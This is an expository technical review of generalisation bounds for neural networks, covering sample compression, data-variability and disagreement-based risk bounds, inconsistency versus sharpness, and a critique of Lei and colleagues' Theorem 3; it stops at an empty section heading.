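Lei and colleagues derive a bound on test risk from ε and η using sample compression, which Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth introduced in 1986. *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a protocol between two players. The compressor receives a labelled training set and passes on a few of its examples, possibly with a short string of bits. The reconstructor receives only this message and must produce a classifier that correctly labels every example in the original training set.

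In their example, points in the plane have a positive label if they lie inside an unknown rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. The compressor keeps at most four points, the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest positive ones. The reconstructor returns the smallest axis-parallel rectangle around them. This rectangle contains every positive point in the training set and lies inside the true rectangle, so it contains no negative points.

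This gives a bound on test risk for the following reason. Fix k positions in the training set before seeing any data, say the 3rd, 17th, 20th and 41st. A classifier built from the examples at those positions is independent of the other n − k examples, which are therefore a proper test set for it. If its test risk is above t, it gets all of them right with probability at most (1 − t)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, which is at most e^(−t(n−k)). Of course, the compressor chooses the positions after seeing the data. But there are only C(n, k) ways to choose k positions from n, and by the union bound the chance that any of them misleads us is at most C(n, k) times the chance for one. Setting this equal to δ gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

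test risk ≤ (ln C(n, k) + ln(1/δ))/(n − k).

For the rectangle with n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.0037.

Littlestone and Warmuth also asked whether every class of finite VC dimension d has a compression scheme whose size depends only on d. Shay Moran and Amir Yehudayoff found one in 2016, but its size was exponential in d. In November 2026 Cai and colleagues proved that on the order of d² log² d examples and d log² d extra bits are enough. A multi-agent AI system at Google found the proof autonomously. The classifier that Cai and colleagues' scheme reconstructs is a weighted vote among members of the class and need not belong to the class itself. *Proper sample compression schemes for VC classes* (Chernikov, 2026) gives a scheme whose classifier does belong to the class, but its size is still exponential in d. It is not known whether on the order of d examples always suffice. These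 results don't help much with large neural networks, because d usually exceeds n and the compressed set would be larger than the training set.

Data variability differs from sample compression in two ways. The learning algorithm itself has to do the reconstruction, and it has to reproduce the full model's predictions on new inputs to within ε. An algorithm that returns the same model for any data is perfectly reproducible in this sense, even from an empty subset, but it does not give a compression scheme because it gets training labels wrong.

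### The upper bound, step by step

R(f) is the test risk of f under 0-1 loss, averaged over seeds, and V is the set of examples left out of T.

The first step compares the two models' test risks. Where f and g predict the same label, they are either both right or both wrong. Their losses can differ only where their predictions differ, and then by at most 1, so

|R(f) − R(g)| ≤ P(f(x) ≠ g(x)) = ε

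for the best subset. This step needs no assumption at all. It holds for any two classifiers, however one obtained them.

The second step bounds g's error on V. To do this, Lei and colleagues introduce Assumption 3, under which the left-out examples are independent draws from some distribution D₁, and f and g disagree on D₁ with probability at most ε. Under the same assumption, the label of each example from D₁ is the one that g predicts most often over its random seeds.

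Consider an input with label y, and let pᵢ and qᵢ be the probabilities that f and g predict label i. The two models agree with probability Σ pᵢqᵢ, which is a weighted average of the qᵢ and therefore no larger than the largest of them. By the assumption, the largest is q_y. So g's error, 1 − q_y, is at most the probability of disagreement. Averaging over D₁ gives an error of at most ε, and Hoeffding's inequality carries this over to the (1 − η)n examples in V. With probability at least 1 − δ, g's average error on V is at most

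Ω = ε + √(ln(1/δ)/(2(1 − η)n)).

The third step goes from V to new examples from the data distribution, and it is the compression argument again. For a subset fixed in advance, Bernstein's inequality bounds R(g) by g's error on V plus a sampling term that is small when the error is small. There are at most (e/η)^(ηn) subsets of the given size. Making the inequality hold for all of them at once, with η at most 1/2, gives

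R(g) ≤ R_V + √(4R_VΔ) + 8Δ, where Δ = η ln(e/η) + ln(1/δ)/n

and R_V is g's error on V. Putting the three steps together, with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

R(f) ≤ Ω + √(4ΩΔ) + 8Δ + ε.

This bound is Theorem 3 of Lei and colleagues. For large n it is of order 1/√n + ε + η ln(1/η). They point out that one can estimate it from the network's predictions, without labels or access to the weights, and that the number of parameters does not appear in it.

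The union bound in the third step is needed to rule out splits on which g does much better on V than on new examples. Such splits can occur even though g has never seen the examples in V, because whoever picks T also picks V. For example, suppose 1,000 of 10,000 training examples have wrong labels, and T is a subset of 5,000 that contains all 1,000. Four fifths of the labels in T are still right, so g may well learn the true rule. It then makes no errors on V, where every label is correct, but errs on 10% of new examples, whose labels are wrong as often as those in the full training set. A selection method that favours difficult examples would tend to produce this kind of split.

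### Whether the assumptions can hold

Assumption 3 requires the left-out examples to behave like independent draws. But T is the best subset for this particular training set, and knowing this generally gives us information about V. In the coin example, if a zero and a one reproduce the mean exactly, then the other 98 flips must contain exactly 49 ones, so any 97 of them determine the last. Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to such a collection without further argument.

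The condition on labels is harder to satisfy. Suppose a fraction q of all labels is wrong at random. An η-subset can hold at most ηn of the roughly qn mislabelled examples, so when η is below q, some of them are in V. Assumption 3 then requires g to predict the wrong label for these examples more often than any other label, even though g was not trained on them and the inputs don't indicate which labels are wrong.

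Assumptions 2 and 3 together are inconsistent with label noise. As n goes to infinity and η to zero, ε goes to zero by Assumption 2, and so do Ω, Δ and the bound on R(f). Lei and colleagues take this limit as a sign that their bound converges properly. But unpredictable label noise keeps every classifier's test risk above zero, so at least one of the assumptions must be false for such data. Assumption 3 is the one to reject, because Assumption 2 can still hold. An algorithm with enough data may well settle on the same classifier from a small fraction of it.

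Fortunately the bound doesn't need it. Assumption 3 serves only to estimate g's error on V without labels, and V is part of the training set, so its labels are known. One can simply count the errors and use

R(f) ≤ R_V + √(4R_VΔ) + 8Δ + ε,

which requires only that the n training examples are independent draws from the data distribution. Label noise then shows up in R_V, where it belongs. Estimating ε still takes new inputs but no new labels, so the practical advantage is mostly intact.

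Lei and colleagues computed R_V and plotted it against ε. On both data sets, R_V stayed at or below ε when ε was under roughly 0.5. This somewhat supports the conclusion of the second step, though the benchmarks' labels are mostly clean and the subsets probably included many of the harder images. It isn't evidence for the independence assumption.

### The size of the bound

Whether Theorem 3 is useful depends on the term 8Δ. Almost all of this term is 8η ln(e/η), which does not shrink as n grows, because the number of η-subsets grows exponentially in n and its logarithm divided by n stays roughly constant. In the rectangle example, the compressed set had four points however large the training set was, so the logarithm of the number of subsets grew only like ln n and, divided by n, went to zero.

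| η | Subset of 50,000 | 8η ln(e/η) | Sharpest version, no errors on V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25,000 | 6.8 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 5,000 | 2.6 | 0.30 |
| 0.027 | 1,350 | 1.0 | 0.12 |
| 0.01 | 500 | 0.45 | 0.055 |
| 0.001 | 50 | 0.06 | 0.008 |

At η = 0.1, the smallest fraction that Lei and colleagues tested, the term alone is 2.6, so the bound is vacuous at every point on their measured curves, even with ε = 0. The term falls below 1 only when η is under about 0.027. Suppose that training on 500 of 50,000 images (η = 0.01) reproduced the full network with only 10% disagreement (ε = 0.1), which is surely optimistic for CIFAR-10. Theorem 3 would then give a test risk of at most 0.81 with 95% confidence.

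The bound is loose partly because its constants are generous, but better constants only bring it below 1 and still leave it far from the true error. The last column of the table uses the exact count of subsets and the exact probability that a bad classifier makes no error on V. At η = 0.1 this gives 0.30 for a subset model that makes no errors on the 45,000 left-out examples. If the model errs on 10% of them, the sharpest version of the bound gives about 0.50, five times the observed error.

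The experiments and the theorem do not support each other in the way the paper presents them. The experiments show that larger training sets make networks easier to reproduce from a tenth of the data, but the theorem guarantees that reproducible networks have a low test risk only if the fraction is far smaller than a tenth. Reproducible networks may still generalise well, but the theorem does not establish this for any network in the experiments.

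### A subset drawn at random

The union bound is there because someone looked at the data before choosing T. If one draws T at random, or chooses it in any other way without looking, V is an honest test set and there is only one subset to cover, so Hoeffding's inequality applies directly to g's error on V. With h examples in V, adding the first step of the previous proof gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

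R(f) ≤ R_V + √(ln(1/δ)/(2h)) + P(f(x) ≠ g(x)).

At 95% confidence, the sampling term is 0.017 for 5,000 held-out examples. It is 0.006 for the split that gave 2.6 above, which has 5,000 examples in T and 45,000 left out. The disagreement will be larger than for the best subset, but it would have to be far larger to cancel the drop from 2.6 to 0.006.

The disagreement between f and g must be measured on new inputs, because f trained on the examples in V. If f fits their labels perfectly, its disagreement with g on V is just g's error rate there, which doesn't measure how often the two models disagree on new inputs. The new inputs need no labels, but they must come from the same data distribution, and neither model may have used them in training. Estimating the disagreement from u new inputs adds a sampling term of √(ln(1/δ)/(2u)).

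Here is the calculation with invented but plausible numbers. Out of 50,000 labelled images, 45,000 go to training g and 5,000 stay out. Suppose that g errs on 6% of the 5,000, and that f and g disagree on 5% of 10,000 new unlabelled images. To have 95% confidence overall, allow each of the two estimates to fail with probability 0.025:

| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| Error of g on 5,000 held-out images | 0.060 |
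| Sampling term for that error | 0.019 |
| Disagreement on 10,000 unlabelled images | 0.050 |
| Sampling term for the disagreement | 0.014 |
| Bound on the test risk of f | 0.143 |

Exact binomial confidence limits, which are tighter than Hoeffding's inequality when the rates are low, bring the total down to about 0.12.

g alone has a better guarantee than f, because its bound leaves out the disagreement and is 0.06 + 0.017 = 0.077. The full model f trained on more data and is probably better, but its bound covers the worst case, in which f is wrong wherever the two disagree. Someone who only wants a certificate could deploy g. The bound on f is useful when f is already in service, or when the disagreement is small enough that the extra data seem worth the weaker guarantee.

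The choice of h involves a compromise. Holding out only 500 examples raises the sampling term to 0.055 but leaves g closer to f, while holding out 25,000 lowers it to 0.008 but leaves g with half the data. The subset also need not be drawn blindly, though the choice cannot be completely free. One could draw 1,000 random subsets in advance and keep the best, in which case a union bound over the 1,000 subsets raises the sampling term for h = 5,000 from 0.017 to 0.031. Alternatively, one could set 5,000 examples aside and use a method such as selection via proxy to choose from the other 45,000. The method can inspect those 45,000 without restriction, and the 5,000 remain a valid test set for the resulting model.

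The basic idea dates from Kääriäinen's *Generalization Error Bounds Using Unlabeled Data* (2005), which used unlabelled data to estimate how often pairs of classifiers disagree. Kääriäinen applied this to cross-validation, in which one splits the data into, say, ten parts and trains ten models, each without one of the parts. Averaging R(f) ≤ R(gⱼ) + P(f ≠ gⱼ) over the ten models gⱼ bounds the error of the model f trained on all the data, and each labelled example is used for testing once. (Combining the ten models into a single predictor is also possible, but changes the algorithm.) Kääriäinen tried the method on MNIST with support vector machines, which separate two classes by the flat surface with the widest margin, and judged that the bound might be tight enough for practical use.

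*Bound to Disagree* (2026) varied the number of unlabelled images used to measure disagreement from 108 to 10,800, in an experiment with convolutional networks on MNIST and random subsets of the training data. Below about 1,000 images the bound varied a lot between repetitions, and above that it hardly improved, so the paper recommends using between 1,000 and 2,000. By Hoeffding's inequality, more images would seem necessary, since the sampling term is 0.043 with 1,000 images and a failure probability of 0.025. But digits are easy to classify, so models rarely disagree on them, and the binomial limits are much tighter when disagreement is rare. If two models agree on all 1,000 images, their disagreement is at most 0.0037 at the same confidence. For models that disagree on 5% of inputs, a few thousand more images would be useful.

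### When the subset reproduces the model exactly

For some algorithms, training on a small subset reproduces the model exactly (ε = 0). A support vector machine is the standard example. When a flat surface can separate the two classes, the surface with the widest margin depends only on the points that touch the margin. In d dimensions, training on some set of at most d + 1 of these points gives the same classifier.

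*Stable Sample Compression Schemes* (Hanneke and Kontorovich, 2020) studies compression schemes that are stable, meaning that deleting any subset of the examples outside the compressed set leaves the classifier unchanged. This is stronger than requiring ε = 0 for one subset, because it covers every set between T and S.

Stability makes it easy to bound the expected test risk, by an argument that Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis gave in 1974. Suppose we draw n + 1 examples, train on the first n, and test on the last, and then compress all n + 1. If the last example is not in the compressed set, then by stability training on the first n gives the same model as training on all n + 1, and that model gets the last example right. An error is therefore possible only if the last example is one of the k in the compressed set. By symmetry this has probability at most k/(n + 1), so the expected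 test risk is also at most k/(n + 1). At η = 0.1 this bound is at most 0.1, while Theorem 3 gave 2.6 for the same fraction.

A bound that holds for most training sets takes a little more. In 2020, *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* (2020) removed the factor ln n that the union over subsets brings in. One way to see why it can go is to divide the training set into 2k blocks of equal size, without looking at the data. The k compressed examples lie in at most k of the blocks. By stability, training on k blocks that contain them gives the same model as training on everything, and the remaining k blocks, half of the data, are a test set. The union bound now has to cover at most 4ᵏ choices of blocks, whatever n is. With probability at least 1 − δ,

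test risk ≤ (2/n)(k ln 4 + ln(1/δ)).

Hanneke and Kontorovich extended the improvement to bounds that use the margin instead of the dimension. If all points lie within distance r of the origin and the margin is γ, the test risk of a support vector machine is of order (r²/γ² + ln(1/δ))/n. This is the best possible rate, and it can be small even in a space with infinitely many dimensions. They also allowed for training errors.

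### Projective boundaries

In Vapnik and Chervonenkis's argument, an error on the new example implies that the example would enter the compressed set, but an example can enter the set without being an error. If the converse also held, one could compute the distribution of the risk instead of bounding it. In *Exact Risk-Complexity Laws for Projective Boundaries in Scenario Optimization and Distribution-Free Certification* (September 2026), Calafiore worked out when this is possible.

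The setting is more general than classification. A rule turns a sample into an acceptance set, and its risk V is the probability that a new observation falls outside this set. (V now stands for a probability, no longer for the left-out examples.) The boundary is the part of the sample that is responsible for the acceptance set, and it has to satisfy two conditions:

- If one splits the sample into a part to train on and a part to hold out, the rule trained on the first part accepts everything in the second exactly when the first part contains the whole boundary.
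- As long as the boundary stays in, deleting other observations does not change the boundary.

Calafiore calls this a proper projective boundary. In the simplest case, the rule accepts every number up to the largest one in the sample, and that largest number is the boundary. The rule rejects a held-out number only if it is larger than every number in the training part, in which case it was the boundary of the whole sample.

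To find the distribution of V, draw M new observations after the n in the sample. Given the sample, the rule accepts all of them with probability (1 − V)^M. Since all n + M observations are exchangeable, we might as well draw them together and choose at random which n to train on. By the first condition, the rule accepts the other M exactly when the chosen n include the boundary of the whole collection. For a boundary of k observations this has probability C(n, k)/C(n + M, k). By the second condition, the boundary of the chosen n is then also the boundary of the whole. If K is the size of the boundary, and p_n(k) the probability that a sample of size n has a boundary of size k, it follows that

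E[(1 − V)^M | K = k] = (p_{n+M}(k)/p_n(k)) · C(n, k)/C(n + M, k).

These moments for M = 1, 2, 3, … determine the distribution of V. When the boundary always has the same size k, the first factor is 1 and V has a beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1, whose mean is k/(n + 1). The bound from 1974 then becomes an equality, which holds for every data distribution without ties and requires knowing only k. If the size varies but never exceeds k, the same beta distribution gives an upper bound on the probability that V is large.

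A support vector machine fits this framework if "accepted" means that an example has the right label and lies outside the margin. A new example changes the solution exactly when it is not accepted. V is then at least as large as the test risk. Except in degenerate arrangements of points, the boundary consists of the points that determine the solution, of which there are at most d + 1. The table shows what each argument gives for separable data with d = 20 (so k = 21) and n = 10,000, at 95% confidence.

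| Argument | Bound on test risk |
|---|---|
| Union over all subsets of 21 examples | 0.0151 |
| Stability and blocks | 0.0064 |
| Beta distribution for a boundary of at most 21 | 0.0029 |

The mean of that beta distribution is 0.0021, so little further improvement is possible. For stable schemes whose boundary is not proper, Calafiore instead uses one of Hanneke and Kontorovich's bounds that allow training errors. With its published constants, that bound is 0.15 here, even with no training errors.

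When the size k of the boundary is random, using the beta distribution for the observed k can give the wrong expected risk. Take points in the plane whose two coordinates are independent, and accept everything that is at most as large as the sample maximum in both coordinates. The boundary is a single point if the same point has both maxima, which happens with probability 1/n, and otherwise two points. For n = 20 and k = 1, the formula with M = 1 gives an expected acceptance probability of (20/21)·(20/21), so the expected risk is 0.093. It is also 0.093 for k = 2. The beta distribution for k = 1 would give 1/21, or 0.048, about half the true value. In another of Calafiore's examples, where the boundary consists of the points that no other point exceeds in both coordinates, the same mistake gives a risk that is too low for k = 1 (0.048 instead of 0.093) and too high for k = 9 (0.43 instead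 of 0.32).

Points that look important also do not always form a boundary. Suppose 20 points are scattered on a circle of circumference 1, and the model accepts everything except the largest gap between neighbours. The two points at the ends of that gap fail the second condition, because deleting a point elsewhere can merge two gaps into a larger one, so the other 18 points matter too. With k = 2, the beta distribution would give a mean risk of 0.095, but the average length of the largest gap is 0.18.

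Calafiore proves that the observed size alone cannot give a guarantee conditional on that size. For any n, any k from 1 to n and any risk q below 1, there is a rule that always accepts its whole sample and, whenever it reports size k, can be reconstructed from k observations but has risk above q. The rule accepts everything and reports size zero unless all n observations fall into one tiny interval. In that case it accepts only that interval and k other short ones, whose positions encode k of the observations. This event is very rare, so the example does not contradict guarantees that average over all samples. But a guarantee conditional on the size also requires knowing how p_n(k) changes with n, from theory or simulation.

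Neural networks do not normally have a boundary in this sense, since nearly every training example moves the weights a little. *Sample Compression for Self Certified Continual Learning* (2025) notes that until recently there was no sample compression scheme for deep networks. Pick-to-Learn, a procedure that Paccagnan and colleagues proposed in 2024, trains a network so that it depends on few examples by construction. As *Sample Compression Unleashed* (2024) describes it, the procedure starts from an initial network, finds the training example with the largest loss, adds it to the compressed set, and trains on that set. It repeats this until the network is correct on every example outside the set.

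If the seed is fixed and there are no ties, this scheme is stable. Deleting an example that the procedure never picked does not change which example has the largest loss at any stage, so the run is unchanged. But the boundary is not proper, because a new example may have the largest loss at an early stage and enter the set even though the final network of the original run would have classified it correctly. The expected test risk is therefore at most the expected size of the compressed set for n + 1 examples, divided by n + 1, and it can be smaller. The guarantee applies only to the network that Pick-to-Learn produces. To say anything about the test risk of a network trained on all the data in the usual way, one would again have to measure how often the two networks disagree.

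## Retraining on fresh data or with a new random seed

Two networks can disagree because they trained on different data or because they started from different random weights. When a network trained on a subset disagrees with one trained on the full set, both causes contribute. Training twice on the same data with different seeds isolates the effect of the seed. Isolating the effect of the data takes more computation, because it requires training many networks on each of several training sets and averaging over the seeds.

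### Inconsistency and instability

Johnson and Zhang define a measure for each cause. Let f_θ(x) be the list of probabilities that a network with parameters θ assigns to the possible labels of an input x. They compare two such lists p and q by their KL divergence,

KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ),

which is zero when the lists are equal and large when q gives very little probability to a label that p favours.

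Inconsistency is the expected divergence between two networks, θ and θ′, trained on the same set with different seeds:

C = E KL(f_θ(x)‖f_θ′(x)).

For instability, let f̄_Z(x) be the average prediction over all seeds after training on the set Z. Then, for two independent training sets Z and Z′,

S = E KL(f̄_Z(x)‖f̄_Z′(x)).

An algorithm without randomness has C = 0, and one that ignores its data has S = 0.

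### The bound on the expected gap

Johnson and Zhang's Theorem 2.1 combines the sum D = C + S with a third quantity, the mutual information I between the learned parameters and the training set. This is the amount that someone who saw the parameters would learn about the training set, and it is zero if the algorithm ignores its data. The loss must lie between 0 and 1. When the predicted probabilities change, it must change by at most γ/2 times the sum of the absolute changes. With n training examples, the theorem states that for every λ > 0

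E[gap] ≤ γ²ψ(λ)λD + I/(λn), where ψ(λ) = (e^λ − λ − 1)/λ².

We are free to choose λ. A small λ shrinks the first term and inflates the second. If I ≤ nγ²D, then λ = √(I/(nγ²D)) is at most 1, which keeps ψ(λ) below 1, and the bound simplifies to

E[gap] ≤ 2γ√(DI/n).

The proof compares each network with the grand average of all predictions, over all seeds and training sets. This average does not depend on the particular training set, so its expected gap is zero, and subtracting its loss from the network's loss leaves the expected gap unchanged. The remaining difference is small if the network's predictions are close to the grand average. Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the distance between two probability distributions in terms of their KL divergence, shows that the mean square of this difference is at most γ²D. The term with I arises because the training risk is measured on the same examples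 that shaped the parameters. The expected gap can therefore be large only if the predictions vary and the parameters carry information about the training set.

Suppose the loss is the probability that the network gives to wrong labels, for which γ = 1, and that n = 4,000, C = 0.04, S = 0.01 and I = 100 (in natural units). The condition holds, since 100 is less than 4,000 × 0.05 = 200, and the simplified bound is 2√(0.05 × 100/4,000), or about 0.071. The best choice of λ, about 0.77, lowers it to 0.058. Aolin Xu and Maxim Raginsky proved a bound in 2017 that uses I alone. It gives √(I/(2n)), or 0.112, so knowing D roughly halves the bound in this example.

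That advantage disappears when predictions vary more. Once D reaches 1/4, no choice of λ makes the theorem's bound for this loss tighter than √(I/2n). Real networks can exceed that level. Johnson and Zhang measured an inconsistency of 0.30 for ResNet-18 on Food101, a dataset of photographs of 101 dishes, and D includes instability as well as inconsistency.

The value I = 100 is invented, because nobody can measure I for a deep network. I depends on how the distribution of the parameters after training on one set differs from its average over all training sets. Even the small networks in Johnson and Zhang's CIFAR experiments have 1.5 million parameters, so measuring I would mean comparing distributions in 1.5 million dimensions using a few dozen trained networks. They say that sampling could estimate I in theory, but not with a reasonable amount of computation. For a deterministic algorithm,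 I is typically very large or infinite, which makes the bound useless. The theorem therefore gives no usable guarantee for a real network, but it suggests that the gap should rise and fall with D as long as I stays roughly the same.

### When the measures track the gap

To test this, Johnson and Zhang compared many training procedures, each a fixed choice of learning rate, training length and other settings. For each procedure on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they trained 8 networks on each of 4 disjoint sets of 4,000 images. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, they trained 4 networks on each of 4 sets of 120,000. They estimated C and S on separate unlabelled images and compared D with the generalisation gap in cross-entropy loss, the loss that networks usually minimise. This loss has no upper limit, so the theorem does not strictly cover it. Averaging over 8 or 4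 networks leaves some seed noise, which makes the estimates of instability a little too high.

In the first experiments, the learning rate was constant and the final network's parameters were a running average of those from successive steps (iterate averaging). With this setup, D and the gap rose and fell together on all three data sets. On CIFAR, the gap sometimes grew and then shrank during training, and D rose and fell with it.

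Without iterate averaging, D predicted the gap only among procedures with the same learning rate. For the same gap, a higher learning rate gave a higher D, and almost all of the increase came from inconsistency. With a constant learning rate, the parameters keep bouncing around a minimum, and where they end up depends on the last few batches of examples.

The mean of n numbers shows why this kind of noise is misleading. Suppose the algorithm outputs the mean plus random noise of variance τ². The noise adds τ² to both the training risk and the test risk, so the expected gap is still 2σ²/n. But the expected squared difference between the outputs of two seeds, which plays the role of the inconsistency D here, is 2τ², which grows without limit as τ increases. The mutual information I shrinks to compensate. If the data and the noise are normally distributed, it is ½ ln(1 + σ²/(nτ²)), or about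 σ²/(2nτ²) when τ is large, so the product DI approaches σ²/n.

Johnson and Zhang concluded that D is a good guide to the gap only if all the training procedures end with equally little randomness in their final state. Iterate averaging or letting the learning rate shrink to zero can achieve this. Under this condition, D tracked the gap on CIFAR-10 across architectures, batch sizes, learning-rate schedules and amounts of regularisation. They varied fewer settings on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

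Inconsistency alone then did almost as well as D. Kendall's rank correlation is 1 if two rankings order every pair the same way and −1 if they order every pair differently. Its values for the gap were:

| Data | Inconsistency C | C + instability |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| ImageNet | 0.92 | 0.94 |

This is convenient because measuring inconsistency requires only one training set, which can then be the full one. It is also a little surprising, since inconsistency does not directly measure what happens when the data change. These are only rankings, though, so we cannot infer the size of the gap from a given value of C unless we have other procedures to compare it with.

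### Inconsistency against sharpness

Before this work, sharpness was one of the leading predictors of the gap. It measures how quickly the training loss rises when the parameters move away from their final values. Johnson and Zhang compared sharpness with inconsistency across 208 networks in ten cases, each a combination of data set, architecture and training method. Within each case, they trained some networks with the standard objective and others with an objective that also encouraged consistent predictions, low sharpness, or both.

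For each case, they fitted a straight line to predict the gap from one measure, leaving out one network at a time, and recorded the average error on the left-out networks. They standardised all quantities first, so an error near 1 means the measure barely helps predict the gap. They measured sharpness both as the rise in loss after a small step in the worst direction and as the largest curvature. The table shows half of the cases. Its last column gives the error for the better of the two sharpness measures when they are allowed extra labelled data.

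| Network and data | Inconsistency | Rise in loss | Curvature | Sharpness with extra labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 0.10 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.13 |
| EfficientNet, photographs of cars | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.14 |
| RoBERTa, pairs of sentences | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.36 |

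Inconsistency had the smallest error in all ten cases when sharpness was computed on the training data. When sharpness was computed on additional labelled data, it did slightly better than inconsistency in two cases, CIFAR-10 and the cars dataset. This second comparison is fairer because inconsistency also used additional data, although without labels.

The 208 networks provide fewer than 208 independent observations. Each case has only four to six procedures with four networks each, and networks from the same procedure tend to lie close together, so leaving out one network leaves three very similar ones in the fit. Each case therefore mainly tests whether four to six clusters lie on a line. Still, the same pattern in ten cases, with images and text, is fairly good evidence that inconsistency was the better predictor for networks of that generation.

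### Seed variability and a lower bound on risk

Lei and colleagues define a simpler measure that uses only the predicted labels. Their seed variability, AV, is the probability that two networks trained on the same data with different seeds give different labels to a new input.

Seed variability gives a lower bound on test risk. Let e(x) be the fraction of seeds for which the network gets the input x wrong. If two networks disagree on x, at least one of them is wrong, and this has probability 1 − (1 − e(x))². Now average over inputs. The average of e(x) is the test risk R, and the average of a square is at least the square of the average, so

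AV ≤ 1 − (1 − R)², which rearranges to R ≥ 1 − √(1 − AV).

If AV = 0.19, for example, the test risk is at least 0.10. The only assumption is that ties between labels have probability zero.

With two classes, two wrong networks always agree with each other, so disagreement requires exactly one of them to be wrong. The probability of this is 2e(x)(1 − e(x)), and its average is at most 2R(1 − R). If R is at most 1/2, it follows that

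R ≥ (1 − √(1 − 2AV))/2.

For AV = 0.19, this gives 0.106. The improvement is larger when networks disagree often. For AV = 0.42, the general bound is 0.24 and the binary bound is 0.30.

The general bound is only slightly stronger than a simple one. Two networks that each err with probability R disagree with probability at most 2R, so the risk is at least AV/2, which is 0.095 for AV = 0.19.

In experiments by Lei and colleagues, low variability (AV) went with low test error. Their lower bounds show only that high variability implies high risk, so the bounds do not fully support the experiments, although Lei and colleagues write that they do. AV alone cannot give an upper bound on risk, because a constant classifier has AV = 0 whatever its risk.

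### Experiments with seed variability

In their 2022 experiments, Lei and colleagues trained image generators to make 100,000 synthetic images for each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and estimated AV on those images. They measured test error on the real test sets. Networks may disagree more or less often on synthetic images than on real ones, so the absolute values of AV are less reliable than the comparisons between networks.

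They first trained three architectures in three ways, with ten seeds each. Settings with higher test accuracy had lower AV. Adversarial training, which uses images altered to mislead the network, lowered accuracy and raised AV, while ordinary data augmentation lowered AV.

They then followed 40 ResNet-18 networks through training, with two initial learning rates on each data set. AV and test error had very similar curves, both falling over the 200 epochs (passes through the training set). The two also fell together as the training set grew.

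Label noise provides a harder test, because test error does not fall steadily when some labels are wrong. Lei and colleagues changed 20% of the training labels at random, kept the same wrong labels for all seeds, and trained 20 networks for 500 epochs. Test error fell, rose and fell again, a pattern called double descent, and AV did the same, most clearly on CIFAR-10. Their explanation is that fitting the wrong labels at first distorts the boundaries between classes, and that the distortion weakens with further training. The curves are compatible with this but don't single it out. (The paper gives two versions of the set-up, a ResNet-10 with a learning rate of 0.0001 and a ResNet-18 with 0.001.)

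The last experiment tested AV as a way to choose between models. They trained five networks for each of 50 architectures (25 plain convolutional networks and 25 ResNets) and ranked the architectures by AV. The rank correlation with test accuracy was above 0.9 in magnitude, higher than for the marginal likelihood, a standard Bayesian criterion for choosing a model without a test set. However, the candidates differed greatly, with some of the convolutional networks having only 2 channels in their first layer and others 32. Ranking such a pool is easier than choosing between several good networks of similar size, which is the more usual problem.

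### Disagreement as an estimate of test error

The lower bound only guarantees that the risk is at least about half the disagreement. In 2020, Preetum Nakkiran and Yamini Bansal noticed that networks trained on separate data sets disagree almost exactly as often as they err. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that this nearly holds even when the networks share their training data and differ only in the seed. One could then estimate test error by training twice and counting disagreements on unlabelled inputs.

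Their averages for ResNet-18 networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images are below. The last column is a calibration error, which comes up again shortly.

| What differs between two runs | Test error | Disagreement | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and initial weights | 0.336 | 0.348 | 0.044 |
| Data only | 0.341 | 0.354 | 0.049 |
| Initial weights only | 0.337 | 0.307 | 0.098 |
| Order of the examples only | 0.335 | 0.302 | 0.101 |

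For the networks that differed only in initial weights, the lower bound of Lei and colleagues gives 0.17, about half the real error. The disagreement itself is only 0.03 below the real error. An underestimate is expected, because networks trained on the same data also share whatever was misleading in it. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, test error was typically 1 to 1.3 times the disagreement when only the initial weights or the order of the examples changed.

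Disagreement also followed small changes in error between architectures and training settings, with rank correlations and R² values generally above 0.85. These values dropped to around 0.6 and 0.7 when networks trained with and without data augmentation were analysed separately, so part of the correlation came from the difference between these two groups.

### Why calibration would explain it

Nakkiran and Bansal had already found that disagreement exceeds error on many inputs and error exceeds disagreement on many others, and that the differences cancel only in the total. This rules out the simple explanation that inputs are either easy, so that every network gets them right, or hard, so that every network guesses at random. If that were true, error and disagreement would be equal on each input.

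Jiang and colleagues showed that the expected disagreement between two networks trained with different seeds equals their expected error if the networks are calibrated as a group, meaning that among all inputs for which a fraction q of networks predict label k, a fraction q have label k. For example, in a two-class problem, two random networks disagree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 on inputs that 90% of networks classify as cats. If 90% of these inputs are cats, the error is 0.9 × 0.1 on the cats plus 0.1 × 0.9 on the others, which is also 0.18, because the true label is distributed like the prediction of one more network. If only 70% are cats, the error rises to 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34, but the disagreement is still 0.18 because it doesn't depend on the true labels.

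The relation can be written as an identity that needs no calibration. Let B be the average squared distance between the list of fractions for the labels and the true label, written as a list with a single 1. Then

R = (AV + B)/2.

This follows from splitting the squared distance between a network's prediction and the truth into the variance over seeds, which equals AV, and a remainder, B. The risk is half the sum of AV and B, so it is at least AV/2, because B cannot be negative. Under calibration, B equals AV, so the risk does too. *It's an Alignment, Not a Trade-off* (2023) uses a split of this kind to show that disagreement equals test error under calibration.

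Jiang and colleagues proved the equality under a weaker condition, which averages the calibration over all classes. They also showed that expected disagreement and expected test error differ by at most the corresponding calibration error. In the table, this bound is 0.098 for different initial weights, while the actual difference is 0.030. The theory covers averages over many seeds and does not explain why the disagreement between a single pair of networks is usually close to the test error as well.

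### How far the estimate can be trusted

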